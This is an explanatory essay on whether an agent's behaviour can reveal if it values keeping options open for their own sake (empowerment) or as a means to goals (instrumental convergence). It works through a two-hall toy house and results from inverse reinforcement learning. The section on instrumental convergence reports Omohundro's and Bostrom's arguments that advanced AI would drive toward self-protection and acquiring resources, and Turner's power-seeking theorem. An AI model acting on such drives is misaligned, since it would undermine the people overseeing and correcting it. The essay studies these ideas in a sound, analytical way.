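# Can behaviour show whether an agent values options for their own sake or for its goals?

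## Two explanations of why an agent keeps its options open

An agent keeps its options open when it prefers actions that leave many things possible afterwards over ones that leave few. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. For example, people save money with no purchase in mind, and Othello players try to maintain mobility, the number of moves available to them on a turn.

One explanation is that the agent values options for their own sake. It would rather be able to do many things than few, whether or not it has a use for any of them. Researchers usually formalise this preference using empowerment, a quantity from information theory. The other explanation is that the agent wants something else, and having options helps it get that. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals make the same means worth pursuing.

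Both explanations can fit the same act. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in the house, and Salge and his co-authors attribute this to an internal motivation that favours being prepared. A sceptic could reply that the owner expects to drink wine one day. Asking precisely whether any behaviour could distinguish the two motives requires a few terms from decision theory.

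### Environments, goals and policies

An environment consists of states, actions, and rules, called dynamics, that give the probability of each next state after each action. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as the agent being in the kitchen with the door shut. In a deterministic environment, every action has one certain result. An environment doesn't include goals, so two agents in the same environment can have opposite goals.

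The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a fixed number to each state or to each transition between states. An ordinary goal is a reward function over outcomes that is not defined in terms of how many options the agent has. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen is an ordinary goal, but a reward of 1 for standing anywhere with three or more exits is not, because it rewards having exits regardless of where they lead.

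Most agents in this theory care less about rewards that come later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step and as 0.81 on the third.

A policy fixes what the agent does in every state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it brings on average:

value = expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

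Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. A policy describes what the agent would do in every state, including states it has never been in. Someone who watches the agent sees only the part of the policy that the agent has carried out.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the measure as a nearly universal utility function in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers of adaptive systems usually have to write a new utility function for each task, but the three researchers wanted one that would suit any creature with sensors and some means of acting, and that the creature could work out from its immediate surroundings. They had biology in mind as well as engineering. A bacterium does better with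 more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and in each case the better-off creature can do more things. They summed up the resulting principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

A measure of an agent's options should capture how closely the later state of the world depends on what the agent does. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain why this can't be measured by counting the actions the agent can perform. Different actions may lead to the same result, and the same action may lead to different results on different occasions. For example, an agent with a hundred buttons that all ring the same bell has no more control than an agent with one.

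Claude Shannon's information theory measures this kind of dependence as mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is already certain has none. Suppose a room has two doors, one to the garden and one to the cellar, and an agent picks one at random. An onlooker who has not seen the pick has one bit of uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and learning which door it picked removes that uncertainty. The mutual information between action and outcome is therefore one bit. If a coin toss decided each time which door led where, learning the door would not reduce the onlooker's uncertainty, and the mutual information would be zero.

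In symbols, with A for the action, S′ for the later state and H for entropy:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The last term is the uncertainty about the later state that remains once one knows the action.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always leaves by the garden door produces no uncertainty about its destination, so there is nothing for knowledge of its action to remove, and yet the cellar remains open to it. Empowerment gets around this by taking the maximum over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its actions:

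empowerment of state s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), starting from s

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a sender can reliably send over a noisy line. The agent's actions correspond to the message sent, and the later states to the message received.

The maximum that defines empowerment is hypothetical. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution of actions that achieves it differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. An agent can stand still in a highly empowered state, because empowerment depends on what it could bring about from there.

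The definition also leaves open what counts as the action A and the later state S′. A may be a single step or a sequence of n steps, giving one-step or n-step empowerment. S′ may be the true state of the world or only what the agent's sensors register. The original papers use the sensors, on the grounds that control an agent can never perceive is no use to it. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) therefore describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". Both choices of S′ give the same result when the agent can see its whole situation.

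In a deterministic environment all this machinery reduces to counting. Once one knows the action, one knows the result, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′), the uncertainty about the result. That uncertainty is greatest when all the reachable results are equally likely. The agent can always make them so, by picking one action for each result and choosing among these at random. With N reachable results, the uncertainty is then log₂N bits, and hence

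empowerment = log₂N

An agent on a grid with four moves that reliably lead to four different squares has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*). Each doubling of the number of reachable results adds one bit, and an agent with only one possible result has zero.

If the earlier room with two doors had a third that also led to the garden, an agent that used all three equally often would reach the garden two times in three, and the mutual information would be 0.918 bits. If the agent chose the cellar half the time and split the other half between the garden doors, the mutual information would rise to one bit, which is the maximum. The extra door therefore adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, which depends on how many places it can reach and not on how many ways it can reach them.

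Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If each of the original two doors leads to the wrong place one time in ten, the agent's empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.531, and if the doors go wrong half the time, it drops to zero. The agent can still reach two places in both cases, so a count of reachable places would not show the drop.

One of the first experiments with empowerment shows how completely the measure depends on the dynamics. Klyubin and colleagues put a simulated agent on an unbounded grid where it could move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. It could reach 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid. When they added a box that the agent could not move, empowerment fell in the cells around it, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box and see its position, empowerment near the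 box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now control the box's position as well as its own. The calculation was the same in both cases and did not include any judgement of whether boxes were good or bad.

Empowerment is a number assigned to a state. An agent with an empowerment drive values high empowerment as an end, and recalculates it when the dynamics change. Salge and colleagues even suggest that evolved organisms with no specific goal behave as if they had such a drive.

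An organism can value options for their own sake even if evolution gave it that taste because options help organisms to survive. Salge and colleagues borrow from biology the distinction between a proximate cause, the mechanism that produces a behaviour, and an ultimate cause, the reason natural selection favoured that mechanism. Their example is curiosity, which arose because it tended to be useful, though a curious animal may still act on it when doing so is harmful. An empowerment drive would be a proximate cause of the same sort. Saying that an agent values options for their own sake therefore describes its present motive, not the origin of that motive.

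### Instrumental convergence

Nothing in the definition of empowerment refers to a goal. The other explanation starts from goals and arrives at much the same behaviour.

The best-known statements of the instrumental explanation concern artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show some common "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The term therefore describes what a system will do, whereas an empowerment drive concerns what an agent values. An agent could easily have a drive towards options in Omohundro's sense while valuing options only as a means.

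Bostrom (2012) named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard formulation in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis says that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses survival, the preservation of one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

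Keeping options open is not a separate entry in that list, though survival and resources would help an agent to do it. Later theorists made the connection directly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who tried to show that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is conducive to power under most reward functions. They defined power by a formal measure that they named POWER.

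Researchers disagree about how strong a claim the evidence supports. Thorstad points out that even if something is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He argues that the leading formal and informal defences fail to establish that agents will pursue such things to a catastrophic degree.

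A much weaker claim is enough to make motives hard to infer from behaviour, namely that an agent with a goal needs no separate drive for each means to it. Bostrom makes this point in objecting to Omohundro's use of the word "drive". Nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although a great many do so, generally because trouble with the tax office would interfere with whatever else they want. The typical taxpayer places no value on tax forms themselves, but has other wants and can work out that filling out the forms serves them.

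A planner with an ordinary goal compares courses of action by how much reward they lead to. If the courses that keep more options open tend to lead to more reward, the planner will tend to choose them, even though its reward function has no term for keeping options open.

Both explanations can account for an agent trying to stay alive. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a condition in which all actions have the same effect, so that a dead agent has an empowerment of zero. An agent with an empowerment drive will therefore try to stay alive. But so will many agents with ordinary goals about the future, because, as Bostrom observes, an agent that survives can keep working towards its goal. He adds that this holds even for agents that place no value on their own survival. Seeing an agent dodge a falling rock is therefore very weak evidence of whether it values options for their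 own sake or for its goals.

### A house with two halls

A small example shows the overlap exactly. An agent stands at the entrance of a house and can enter hall H or hall K. Hall H opens onto rooms A, B and C, while hall K opens onto room A only. The agent cannot wait in a hall or turn back, so on its second step it must enter one of the rooms its hall opens onto. Once it enters a room, it stays there. Every move works as intended, and the agent can see where it is.

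Because the house is deterministic, one-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places the agent can be in after one more step. From hall H the agent can reach three places, so its empowerment there is log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits. From hall K it can reach one, so its empowerment is log₂1 = 0. The rooms also have zero empowerment, since an agent in a room can only stay there. A longer horizon would not change the figures for the halls, because an agent in H could still end up in only three places and an agent in K in only one.

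Empowerment alone does not determine behaviour, because one can build different kinds of agent around the same measure. Here, the empowerment agent is one that receives the one-step empowerment of each state it enters as its reward, and maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. If it goes to H, it receives 1.585 on the first step and nothing afterwards, and if it goes to K, it receives nothing, so it goes to H whatever its discount factor.

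The simplest agents with ordinary goals each want to be in one particular room. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for entering its room and nothing for anything else. The reward can only come on the second step, so its discounted value is γ. The table gives the most that each agent can obtain through each hall.

| What the agent wants | By way of H | By way of K | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.585 | 0 | H |
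| Room A | γ | γ | either |
| Room B | γ | 0 | H |
| Room C | γ | 0 | H |

Of the three single-room goals, two require hall H, one can be reached equally well through either hall, and none requires hall K. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, because an agent that wants room B and an agent that wants room C make the same first move even though they will stay in different rooms for good.

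The result does not depend on the agent's caring about one room only. Suppose that it assigns some reward to each room, a to room A, b to B and c to C. Hall H is then worth γ times the largest of the three numbers, and hall K is worth γ times a. The largest of three numbers cannot be smaller than one of them, so H is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever B or C is worth more to the agent than A. Everything that the agent can get through K it can also get through H, just as soon and at no extra cost. (An agent could of course like hall K itself, perhaps for the wallpaper, and would then have a reason to go there. The goals considered here concern the rooms alone.)

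Both explanations therefore predict that the agent will go to hall H. On the empowerment explanation, it goes there because the hall has three doors. On the instrumental explanation, it goes there because the room it wants is behind one of them, or at least because it loses nothing by going there. When an outside observer sees the agent walk into H, that behaviour fits both an empowerment agent and an agent with any of the single-room goals. Could the observer learn which explanation is true by watching for as long as they like, but only in this house and with its doors unchanged?

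## What behaviour in a single environment can and cannot show

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does, by searching for the reward function behind the agent's policy in an environment that the observer knows. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first formal treatment and identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that this remains true even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so watching the agent in the house for longer will not by itself reveal its motive.

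What an observer can learn depends on which hypotheses they compare and what they see. Two hypotheses are behaviourally identifiable, relative to a kind of observation, if some possible observation of that kind fits one and not the other. For example, an agent that wants room B and an agent that wants room C both enter hall H, so an observer needs to see which room the agent enters, not just which hall, to distinguish the two hypotheses.

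A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as entrance, hall H, room B. It is the least informative kind of observation considered here. If the agent goes into K, its whole policy also specifies what it would have done in H, which the trajectory doesn't show. An observer might also see the agent's policies in several environments whose doors are in different places.

Skalse and Abate (2024) generalise this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a data source as a function that maps each reward function to what an observer would see if the agent had that reward function. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. Each source therefore divides the possible reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and an observer can at best learn which group contains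 the true one.

### Differences of unit and differences of motive

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between ambiguity that more experiments can remove and ambiguity that no experiment can.

Amin and Singh call the irremovable part representational unidentifiability. Much of it comes from the choice of scale and zero point. Suppose one agent gets 1 for each step in room B and 0 everywhere else, while another gets 7 in room B and 5 everywhere else. The second agent gets at least 5 per step whatever it does, so only the extra 2 in room B affects its choices, just as only the extra 1 affects the first agent's. The two agents therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment with these states. Amin and Singh call such reward functions behaviourally equivalent and argue that they are not really different rewards.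 They suggest writing each function in a standard form by subtracting its lowest reward from all its rewards and dividing by the range, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

Indifference causes another kind of representational unidentifiability. If an agent receives the same reward whatever happens, every policy is optimal for it, so it may happen to act exactly like an agent that wants room B. No number of experiments can rule this out. Amin and Singh therefore only require a method to recover the agent's reward function, up to the choice of units, when the agent is not indifferent to everything.

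Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions differ in substance but make the same behaviour optimal in the environments observed so far. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a small maze that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also receive a smaller reward at a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit every move the agent makes in that maze, but moving the walls can distinguish them.

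They estimated how much this matters by simulating agents in mazes of ten squares by ten, where one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. They then used standard methods to infer the rewards from the agent's complete policy in a single maze, repeating this for a hundred random mazes with various settings. Even the best combination had an error above 5 at the square where its estimate was furthest off, which is more than half the largest reward.

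An experiment could resolve the doubt about the agent in the house, because wanting room B and liking hall H are different motives, not the same motive in different units. If hall K also opened onto B, an agent that wanted only B would no longer care which hall it took, while one that liked H would still take H.

### Some reward fits any policy

An observer who allows every possible reward function can explain any behaviour at all. Take any policy, sensible or not, and write π(s) for the action that it takes in state s. Now define a reward function as follows:

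R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy receives 1 on every step, so its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No agent can receive more than 1 on any step, so the policy is optimal. An agent whose policy differs in some state it might reach receives 0 there instead of 1, so its total is strictly lower. The reward function therefore rationalises the original policy strictly, which the zero reward cannot do.

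The proof doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it works for any environment. If the agent walks into K, we can attribute to it a reward for walking into K. If it walks into H on the first run and K on the second, we can include the run number in the state and attribute to it a reward for H on the first run and for K on the second.

This is a poor explanation, because it only restates what the agent did as a goal. But it satisfies the definition of a reward function, and it does not depend on how many options the agent has. If someone claims that the agent has "some ordinary goal" and counts every such function as one, no behaviour in the house could contradict the claim.

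The claim is more informative when its defender specifies which goals count. Suppose only goals about the rooms count. None of these goals can make K strictly better than H, so an agent that would accept a small loss to enter K has some other motive.

### Rewards attached to states

Attaching rewards to states, and not to actions, is a common way of narrowing the hypotheses. For this case Ng and Russell found an exact test of whether a reward function makes a given policy optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

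(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the next states after action a, and P_π is the corresponding table for the actions that the policy takes. I is the identity matrix. The middle factor multiplied by R is shorthand for a sum:

(I − γP_π)⁻¹R = R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …

This sum, V, gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy from that state on. The test then becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. This means that the policy's action must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. The reward for the present state drops out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the test this way.

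Applied to the house, the test becomes a few inequalities. Let the halls have rewards h and k and the rooms a, b and c, and suppose that the agent enters H and then B. An agent collects a state's reward on every step that it spends there, so staying in room B for good is worth b/(1 − γ). (In the earlier version of the house each prize came only once, on entry, but the rooms keep the same order of value.) The policy is optimal if and only if

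h + γb/(1 − γ) ≥ k + γa/(1 − γ), and b ≥ a, and b ≥ c

With γ = 0.9, the first inequality is h + 9b ≥ k + 9a, which many sets of numbers satisfy. An agent might even dislike hall H (h = −5) but accept it to reach room B (b = 1). If it values everything else at 0, the left side is 4 and the right side is 0.

Because the inequalities are linear, the sum of any two reward functions that pass the test also passes it. If wanting B and liking H each fit the agent's behaviour, so does any mixture of the two. The observer therefore has to consider whether the agent has one motive, the other, or both.

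The next table returns to prizes that come once, on entry, and lists four reward functions that rationalise the walk into H.

| Reward function | Value by way of H | Value by way of K | Best room from H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering room B | γ | 0 | B |
| 1 for entering hall H | 1 | 0 | any |
| One-step empowerment of each state entered | 1.585 | 0 | any |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | any |

All of these also fit an agent that goes on to room B. If it goes on to room C instead, a prize in B no longer explains its behaviour, but a prize in C can. The zero reward rationalises entering H only in the weak sense, since it rationalises entering K equally well.

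The empowerment values differ from the values for liking hall H only by a factor of 1.585. An agent that values the hall for its three doors will therefore behave the same in this house as one that values it for its wallpaper, as long as the doors stay as they are. Liking the wallpaper is an ordinary goal because it is not defined by the number of options. If the observer has to consider such goals, no amount of watching in this one house can show that the agent has an empowerment drive.

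Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell proposed rules for choosing among them, such as preferring the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. These rules, like a preference for simple explanations, come from the observer rather than from the agent's behaviour.

### What an agent's mistakes reveal

So far the agent has always chosen the best action. Real agents make mistakes, and an observer can learn from these mistakes if serious ones are rarer than minor ones.

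Skalse and Abate work out how much an observer could learn from three kinds of agent. One is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones:

probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that would follow from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that wants room B enters hall H 71 per cent of the time, an agent that wants room A 50 per cent, and an empowerment agent 83 per cent. Once in H, the agent that wants B picks B 58 per cent of the time and each of the other rooms 21 per cent, while the empowerment agent picks all three equally often. If the agents made no mistakes, their behaviour would show much less, because the agent that wants B and the empowerment agent would both enter H every time.

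Theorem 45 in Skalse and Abate's paper shows that two reward functions produce the same policy in a Boltzmann-rational agent if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. An observer who has seen the agent's complete policy can therefore narrow its reward function down to those that differ in these ways, but no further. Theorem 46 shows that the same holds for a maximal causal entropy agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

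Potential shaping moves reward from one moment to another. Give each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's discounted potential when it enters the state and loses the full potential when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting makes it equal to the gain and the two cancel. All courses of action from a given starting state therefore change in value by the same amount, and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

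For example, we can take the agent that receives 1 for entering room B, and give hall H a potential of 1.761 and every other state a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9, the agent now receives 1.585 for entering H, which equals the hall's empowerment. It then loses 1.761 on leaving H for any room, and still gains 1 if the room is B. From the entrance, the discounted loss is 1.585, which cancels the gain. The agent therefore makes the same choices as before, and the same mistakes at the same rate, so its behaviour alone cannot show how much reward it gets from being in H. A pure empowerment agent is different because it loses nothing on leaving H and has no preference for B.

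Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for individual results of an action while leaving the action's average reward the same. Suppose a door leads to the garden nine times in ten and to the cellar otherwise. A reward of 1 for the garden and 0 for the cellar gives an average of 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for the garden and 9 for the cellar. An agent that can only choose whether to use the door will behave identically under both. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that cannot happen. In the house, there is no door between K and B, so the reward for stepping directly from K into B could be enormous without affecting the agent's behaviour.

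The behaviour of a perfectly rational agent reveals less about its reward function than that of a Boltzmann-rational agent. By Theorem 47, an observer who knows every optimal action in every state, including ties, can determine the reward function only up to what Skalse and Abate call optimality-preserving transformations. These keep the same actions optimal but allow any change in the value of each state and in how much worse the other actions are. For example, an agent that values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0 will go through H to B, and so will one that values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0. Their behaviour doesn't reveal that the first prefers C to A and the second prefers A to C. A Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour would reveal this preference, because once in H it would pick its second choice more often than its third.

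An observer who could see all the agent's ties could nevertheless settle one version of the question without changing the house. At the entrance, the empowerment agent strictly prefers H. Inside H, it is indifferent among the rooms, since each has zero empowerment. No goal about the rooms alone can produce both of these preferences, because an agent that valued A, B and C equally would have no reason to prefer H to K. In this house, such an observer can therefore distinguish the empowerment drive from any goal about rooms alone, but not from a liking for H itself.

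Whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm depends on what the observer wants to know, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It often does none if the observer wants to predict or imitate the agent in the same environment. Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions compatible with a Boltzmann-rational policy rank every possible policy in the same order in that environment. But someone who asks why the agent enters H is trying to choose between those reward functions. The reward functions may also imply different behaviour in other environments, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*.

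All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, which is a large assumption in practice. For instance, an agent that wants B and has β = 1.761 enters H 83 per cent of the time, the same as the empowerment agent with β = 1. An observer who does not know β could therefore tell the two apart only by their choice of room. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the agent's discount factor or the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

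### Which explanation an observation could refute

An agent that maximises one-step empowerment and makes no mistakes would never walk into K, since it would receive 0 there and 1.585 in H. A single entry into K would therefore refute the empowerment explanation.

An agent that enters hall K may still have an ordinary goal. It may want to reach room A and have chosen at random between two equally good routes. If it strictly prefers K, and would go there even if that route were slightly worse, then wanting A no longer explains its choice, but liking hall K does.

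The observation "enters K" fits "some goal" but not empowerment, so the two hypotheses are identifiable under the definition. However, every observation in the house that fits empowerment also fits some goal. An observer can therefore rule out an empowerment drive but never all the alternatives to it.

This refutation is possible only because the empowerment hypothesis came with a stated horizon. In a different house, one hall might have four doors to four dead ends, and another a single door to a ballroom with ten exits. Over one step, the hall with four doors has 2 bits of empowerment and the other has none. Over two steps, the first still has 2 bits, but the second has log₂10 ≈ 3.32. Someone who could pick the horizon after seeing the agent's choice could therefore explain either choice by empowerment. Changing the horizon would not help in the house with halls H and K, because H has more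 empowerment than K at every horizon.

The defender also has to say what the agent can perceive. If its sensors registered only that it was in a room, and not which room, all three doors of H would produce the same reading. H would then have zero empowerment, like K, so entering K would not refute anything.

A hypothesis that names a specific goal can be as easy to refute as one that names a drive. One entry into K refutes "the agent wants room B", just as it refutes the empowerment hypothesis. The claim that the agent has some goal is harder to refute, because a defender can replace each refuted goal with another. A fairer comparison would specify in advance which ordinary goals are possible and how likely each one is.

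### How much an entry into hall H should count

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with an agent's observed actions to calculate a probability for each possible reward function. We can do a simple version of this calculation by hand for the house.

Suppose that an agent with an ordinary goal is equally likely to want room A, room B or room C, and that it tosses a coin when both halls suit it equally well. Suppose also that nobody makes mistakes and that the observer sees only which hall the agent enters. An agent that wants B or C always enters H, and one that wants A does so half the time. The probability that an agent with an ordinary goal enters H is therefore

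⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/6

An empowerment agent enters H with probability 1. Seeing the agent enter H therefore multiplies the odds of empowerment by 1 ÷ (5/6), which is 1.2. An observer who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give empowerment a probability of about 55 per cent.

How much the observer learns from further runs depends on whether the agent's goal stays the same. If it does, further entries into H help only to rule out an agent that wants A and has entered H each time by the toss of a coin. Agents that want B or C, two thirds of those with ordinary goals, enter H on every run, so repetition cannot distinguish them from an agent that values empowerment. The probability that an agent with an ordinary goal enters H on all n runs is therefore (2 + ½ⁿ)/3, which never falls below two thirds. The factor in favour of empowerment never exceeds 1.5, and an observer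 who began with even odds never becomes more than 60 per cent confident that the agent values empowerment.

If the agent has a new goal on each run, as a person might want to be in the kitchen in the morning and the bedroom at night, the runs are independent and the factors multiply.

| Entries into H in a row | Factor if one goal persists | Factor if the goal is fresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
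| 2 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 6.19 |

After ten runs without an entry into K, the observer who began with even odds would give empowerment a probability of 86 per cent. Repetition helps because an agent with changing goals will sooner or later want room A and take hall K. Such an agent has an 84 per cent chance of entering K at least once in ten runs, and its first entry would refute the empowerment explanation. If an empowerment agent could enter K by mistake one time in a hundred, an entry would no longer be conclusive, but it would still reduce the odds of empowerment by a factor of about 17.

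These figures depend on the assumptions about goals. The factor is still 1.2 if the agent values every room instead of caring about only one, provided that each room is equally likely to be its favourite and no two rooms tie. But if agents that want A always take hall H, perhaps because its door is already open, then entering H is no evidence either way. Adding a liking for K to the possible goals, as likely as each of the others, raises the factor to 1.6, because an agent with that goal would enter K instead. Adding a liking for H as well lowers it to 1.43.

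Choosing hall H is weaker evidence that the agent values options for their own sake when H opens onto more rooms, because entering H then serves more of the goals the agent might have. Suppose H opens onto n rooms, each equally likely to be the one the agent wants, while K still opens onto only one of them. An agent with an ordinary goal then enters H with probability 1 − 1/(2n), so the factor in favour of empowerment is 2n/(2n − 1). This factor is 1.33 with two rooms, 1.2 with three and 1.005 with a hundred.

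## What it means to write empowerment as a reward

In the calculations so far, the empowerment agent received 1.585 for entering hall H and nothing for entering anywhere else. A list of numbers attached to states is a reward function, which suggests that an empowerment drive may be just one more goal. If so, we can't ask whether an agent has a drive or a goal, because a drive would be a kind of goal. Whether this is right depends on what happens to the numbers when the house changes.

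### Frozen, recomputed and believed empowerment

The claim that an agent's reward is its empowerment can be read in three ways. On the frozen reading, a designer counts the doors once, works out the logarithms and gives the agent the resulting table, which never changes. On the recomputed reading, the agent has a rule that gives new numbers whenever the dynamics change. This is what "empowerment drive" has meant up to now. On the believed reading, the agent applies the same rule to its own model of the house, which may be mistaken. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that uses empowerment to make decisions has only an estimate of its own empowerment, which a poor model of the world will skew.

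If the agent starts with a correct model, the three readings give the same numbers as long as the doors don't move. Suppose a builder moves some doors overnight and the agent doesn't notice. The table shows which hall the agent enters the next morning.

| Rooms off H | Rooms off K | Frozen | Recomputed | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | H | H | H |
| A, C | A, B | H | either | H |
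| A | A, B, C | H | K | H |

Moving one door gives each hall one bit of empowerment, so the recomputed rule makes the agent indifferent. Moving two doors reverses its preference.

An agent with the frozen table simply likes hall H, which makes it the same as the agent that likes the wallpaper. The designer got the number 1.585 by counting doors, but the agent would still go to H if someone bricked up all but one of the hall's doors.

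The agent with the mistaken model also goes to H at first, but after one visit it learns that H now opens only onto A. Its old model shows the same for K, so it believes that both halls have zero empowerment and has no preference between them. It will discover the three doors off K only if it happens to go there. Salge and colleagues say that, unlike measures of curiosity, empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore, and that an agent can be perfectly satisfied with a highly empowered state in a world it knows little about.

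Knowledge can also change an agent's empowerment when the world stays the same. In the earlier room with a garden door and a cellar door, an agent that doesn't know which door is which has zero empowerment, and learning the layout raises it to one bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing the state of the world never lowers an agent's empowerment on average.

So if an observer sees the agent walk into H after the builder has moved two doors, they can't rule out an empowerment drive until they find out whether the agent knew the doors had moved.

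### Putting the exits into the state

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, whose work on inferring rewards from behaviour came up earlier, have also studied what reward functions can express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish facts about what happens from facts about what could happen. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey it without ever going back. They call tasks of this kind modal, and represent them by a reward that depends on the dynamics τ as well as on the state s and the action a. In the house, where every move is certain, the recomputed rule has this form:

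R(s, a, τ) = log₂ N(s′, τ)

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, and N is the number of places the agent could reach from s′ in one more step.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any one set of dynamics, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward does. Holding τ fixed and writing down the modal reward's values gives this function, which is the frozen table. They also prove that no ordinary reward function gives the same ranking under all dynamics, unless the modal reward is what they call vacuous, meaning that its dependence on τ never makes any real difference.

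The switch from H to K does not show whether empowerment is vacuous in this sense. It rules out the frozen table, but an agent that wants room B would also switch halls when the door to B moved. To show that no fixed reward for places can explain the agent's choices, one has to compare them across several arrangements of the doors.

The theorem holds the set of states fixed, so one can get around it by redefining a state. Suppose that a state records the position of every door as well as the agent's location. Each hall can open onto any of seven combinations of rooms (three single rooms, three pairs, or all three), so the two halls allow 49 layouts. With six places for the agent to be, there are 294 states. A fixed table can then assign a reward to each state: log₂3 for being in a hall with three doors, 1 for a hall with two, and 0 everywhere else. An agent that maximises this reward behaves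 exactly like one that recomputes its empowerment. The recomputed reading is therefore an ordinary reward function only if the description of a state includes its exits.

This only works for changes that the description covers. If the builder puts a brick wall behind one of the doors, the state still lists three doors, but the agent can reach only two rooms from the hall. The table gives 1.585 where the recomputed rule gives 1, so it is a frozen table again. One could add walls, locks and doors that stick one time in ten to the description, but to cover every possible change, the state would have to contain the complete dynamics.

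Skalse and Abate object to such tables on practical grounds. To build one for the instruction about returning to the start, a designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back, which takes detailed knowledge of the environment. Reinforcement learning is useful largely because a designer can set a task without that knowledge. This is a good reason not to build agents this way, but an observer can't use it to determine whether an existing agent has a drive or a goal.

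### How finely may one describe an outcome?

If the observer lets states include anything, every drive can be rewritten as a goal about states, and whether the agent has a drive or a goal becomes a question of wording. If states include only places, drives and goals are distinct, but only because the observer has excluded many real goals. A nervous hotel guest may want a room with a second exit, a parent may want the nursery door left open, and a tenant may want never to be locked out. A list of places can't express any of these ordinary goals.

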